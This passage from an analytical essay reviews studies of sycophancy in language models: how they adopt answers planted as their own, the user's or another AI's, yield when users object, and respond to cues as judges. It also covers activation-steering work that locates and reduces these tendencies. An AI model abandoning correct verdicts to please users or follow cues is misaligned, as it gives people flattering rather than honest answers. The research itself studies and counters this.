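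Weak conviction also can't explain why a change of role matters. In Kim and Khashabi's comparison, the same questions were close calls in both roles, yet the Llama models accepted far more in conversation than as judges. A cue is more likely to change the decision when the call is close, but the closeness doesn't determine which cues work. In a close call, for example, an expert's name might help an argument while extra length hurts it.

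### Whose answer is it?

The same study by Wang and Koch tests deference and attachment by changing only who supposedly gave the planted answer. If a model chose 2 for the pharmacist, which moderately favours silence, the prompt might then say, "Note that your previous answer to this question was: 6". Other versions present the 6 as the previous answer of the user or another AI assistant. No version includes an argument for the answer. The table shows how often the planted answer became more probable than the model's original choice.

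| Model | "Your" answer | The user's answer | Another AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.0% | 44.1% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.2% | 60.8% | 48.8% |
| Phi-4 | 17.6% | 17.6% | 10.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.2% | 10.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20.3% | 14.1% | 10.3% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 40.7% | 12.8% | 13.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.2% | 12.2% | 6.8% |

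No model adopted the planted answer more often from the user than from itself. Phi-4 and Qwen 2.5 adopted it equally often from both, but Qwen 2.5 did so every time, so no difference could appear. If deference to the user were the main cause, the middle column would have the highest figures.

#### How much deference is left

The user still had some influence. Seven of the eight models adopted the user's answer more often than another AI's, by 39 percentage points in Qwen 2.5 and 27 in GPT-4o. But in the last four models in the table, the difference was at most about 5 points, and Qwen 3.7 Max adopted the user's answer slightly less often than the other AI's.

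Telling a model what the user answered earlier tests deference only mildly, because the user hasn't objected to the model's verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted the user's answer only 12% of the time in that test. But in Suttle and Lillis's legal cases, with the larger reasoning budget, it changed its decisions far more often when an opposing argument came as a user's reply than in a fresh prompt. Deference may therefore depend on the user replying to the model, in which case the table understates it.

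In a related experiment, Wang and Koch varied the wording of the note instead of whose answer it was said to be. One version read, "Consider position 3 on the scale and evaluate it carefully." This version contained no request to agree, yet GPT-5.4 adopted the position 85% of the time, compared with 12% when the prompt called it the model's own previous answer. The figures were 54% and 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 97% and 18% for Phi-4. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen 2.5 moved more when the position was presented as their own answer than when they were instructed to evaluate it.

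Perhaps the models that shifted more in response to the instruction treat a position they are told to consider as the one the user wants. Such deference to a request would help explain why "The answer should be C" worked so well in Kim and Khashabi's experiment. If so, an order such as "consider that she must report it" could change more verdicts about the pharmacist than Professor Marsh's name would. A judge that reads the same words as part of a text isn't being told to do anything, so its response would be a poor guide to how the same model responds to the order.

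#### How strong is attachment?

Attachment fits the first column of the table best, at least for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen 3.7 Max. But the model never gave the planted answer, so it has to rely on the prompt to treat that answer as its own. A high figure in that column may therefore reflect reliance on the prompt as well as attachment.

The wording may also matter because any number in the prompt draws the model towards it. To check, Wang and Koch reran 20 of the dilemmas on four models with a neutral note, "An earlier response to this question was: X." GPT-4o adopted the answer 11% of the time with this note and 81% of the time when told the answer was its own. The rate rose from 10% to 33% for Qwen 3.7 Max and from 5% to 13% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4-mini adopted the answer slightly less often when told it was its own, 19% of the time compared with 23%, so attachment seems to play no part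 in its response.

Attachment should also make a model defend an answer it takes to be its own. Whenever a model adopted the planted answer, Wang and Koch repeated the note and added an argument for the model's original choice. GPT-4o still preferred the planted answer 26% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 47% and Qwen 2.5 86%. The answer's supposed source no longer made a difference. GPT-4o kept about 24% of the answers it had adopted, whether the prompt attributed them to GPT-4o, the user or another AI.

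Wang and Koch conclude that adopting an answer and keeping it are separate processes. But their comparison of how often a model keeps answers may understate its attachment to its own, because it includes only answers that the model adopted. GPT-4o adopted nearly all of the answers presented as its own and only 17% of those presented as another AI's. The answers it took from another AI therefore probably come from the dilemmas on which it was easiest to persuade, where it might also keep a planted answer more readily. If it kept its supposed own answers just as often on dilemmas where it was harder to persuade, it could still be attached to them.

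Evidence from real answers agrees with the first column, since models that received advice changed their answer about half as often when they could see that answer. Deference makes a model more likely to accept the user's argument and attachment makes it less likely, so their relative strength could explain why some models accept more in conversation than as judges and others accept less. But two opposing effects can fit any result, so this explanation is useful only if each is measured separately in the same model. For example, an experiment could present a verdict as the model's own or somebody else's, then present the same argument as a user's reply or as a text to consider.

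Neither force says anything about length, references or tone, so both can explain gaps in overall flip rates without counting against one taste.

### Looking inside the models

If the same preferences shape both how a model judges arguments and how easily it is persuaded, it should represent a cue similarly when it grades an argument and when it receives one as an objection. White-box studies can look for this similarity in the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes text.

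Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, studied seven kinds of cue, including length and authority, in models that scored answers from 1 to 10. In three of these models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B, they compared activations for the same answer with and without a cue to find the direction in which that cue typically shifts them. They then tested three cues that lower scores. Adding a cue's direction to the activations for an answer without the cue lowered the score as the cue itself would have. Subtracting it when the cue was present brought the score most of the way back. A random shift of the same size had at most about a tenth of the effect.

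The directions for different cues overlap only partly. When Xu and colleagues replaced a cue's direction with another cue's, the effect was 2 to 2.5 times weaker than with the cue's own direction, but 2.8 to 4.5 times stronger than with a random one. Even within the judge role, a model seems to have several related biases. This may be why judges' rankings on length and authority agreed poorly in the tests by Ye and colleagues.

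Their results also show that cues can have uneven effects. Averaged over nine benchmarks, slight padding raised Llama 3.1 8B's scores by about 0.16 points, and an academic-style citation raised them by 0.02. A note that most reviewers had liked the answer, such as "92% of reviewers found this helpful", lowered them by about 0.46. In Kim and Flanigan's experiment, by contrast, notes that a majority endorsed the other option changed about a third of the models' moral answers. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models. But if a single model both lowered its scores for answers that most reviewers liked and changed its own answers to match a majority, a single preference could not explain both behaviors.

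Preferences also differ between models. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that Llama and two other judges preferred expanded answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude slightly preferred shorter ones. So if the same preference affects both judging and being persuaded, it must be specific to each model. Padding an argument should then make Llama more likely to change its moral verdict and Claude slightly less likely, but nobody seems to have tested this.

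#### Yielding has directions too

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studied two of the same models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. In half of the conversations, the user made a false claim and the assistant corrected it. In the other half, the user stated a strong opinion and the assistant stayed neutral. The user then objected, and the researchers compared the model's internal activations for replies in which it gave in with those for replies in which it held firm. Another model had written the assistant's first reply, so the models were abandoning an answer that was presented as theirs but that they had not produced.

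For each model, this gave one direction for yielding on facts and another for yielding on opinions. The cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite, was 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. A classifier trained to recognise yielding on facts scored 0.91 at recognising yielding on opinions in Gemma, but only 0.61 in Llama (guessing would score 0.5). A user's pressure may therefore work through one mechanism in one model and two in another. In models like Llama, tests of factual persuasion might be of little use for predicting moral persuasion, which fits the weak link between the two in Kim and Flanigan's figures.

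Other experiments have changed how much models defer to authority when they answer questions. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, shifting activations against this deference reduced sycophancy in all 30 configurations. In one of them, Qwen3 8B's rate fell from 57% to 25%. Most models ended up with similar rates regardless of where they started, though Llama 3.1 8B remained at 33% or more. Changing a model's activations can therefore alter its response to an authority cue both when it grades and when it answers, but nobody has shown that the two tasks involve the same feature of the activations.

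One small result hints that a model's preference for style can change independently of its tendency to agree. *Beacon* (2025) shifted the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B on 45 items that asked it to choose between two answers. Errors due to fluent wording disappeared, while hedged agreement rose from 27% to 64% of errors. That is roughly 4 of 15 errors before the shift and 7 of 11 after, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

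#### The missing comparison

No published white-box study seems to link the two roles. Xu and colleagues didn't have users argue with their judges, and Baez and colleagues didn't have their models grade anything. Both teams used Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, so a comparison looks feasible. Researchers could find a model's direction for authority while it acts as a judge, then subtract that direction when a user cites Professor Marsh against the model's verdict, and see whether her name loses its effect. In the reverse test, they would subtract the direction for yielding to users while the model grades an argument that she endorses.

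Measuring only the similarity of the two directions would be less convincing. Xu and colleagues recorded activations just before the model gave a score, while Baez and colleagues recorded them after it had finished its reply, and this difference alone could make the directions look unrelated. The directions could also look similar because both reflect a general tendency to say yes, which would affect every argument whether or not it mentioned an expert. The result might also differ between models, since yielding on facts and yielding on opinions shared a direction in Gemma but not in Llama.
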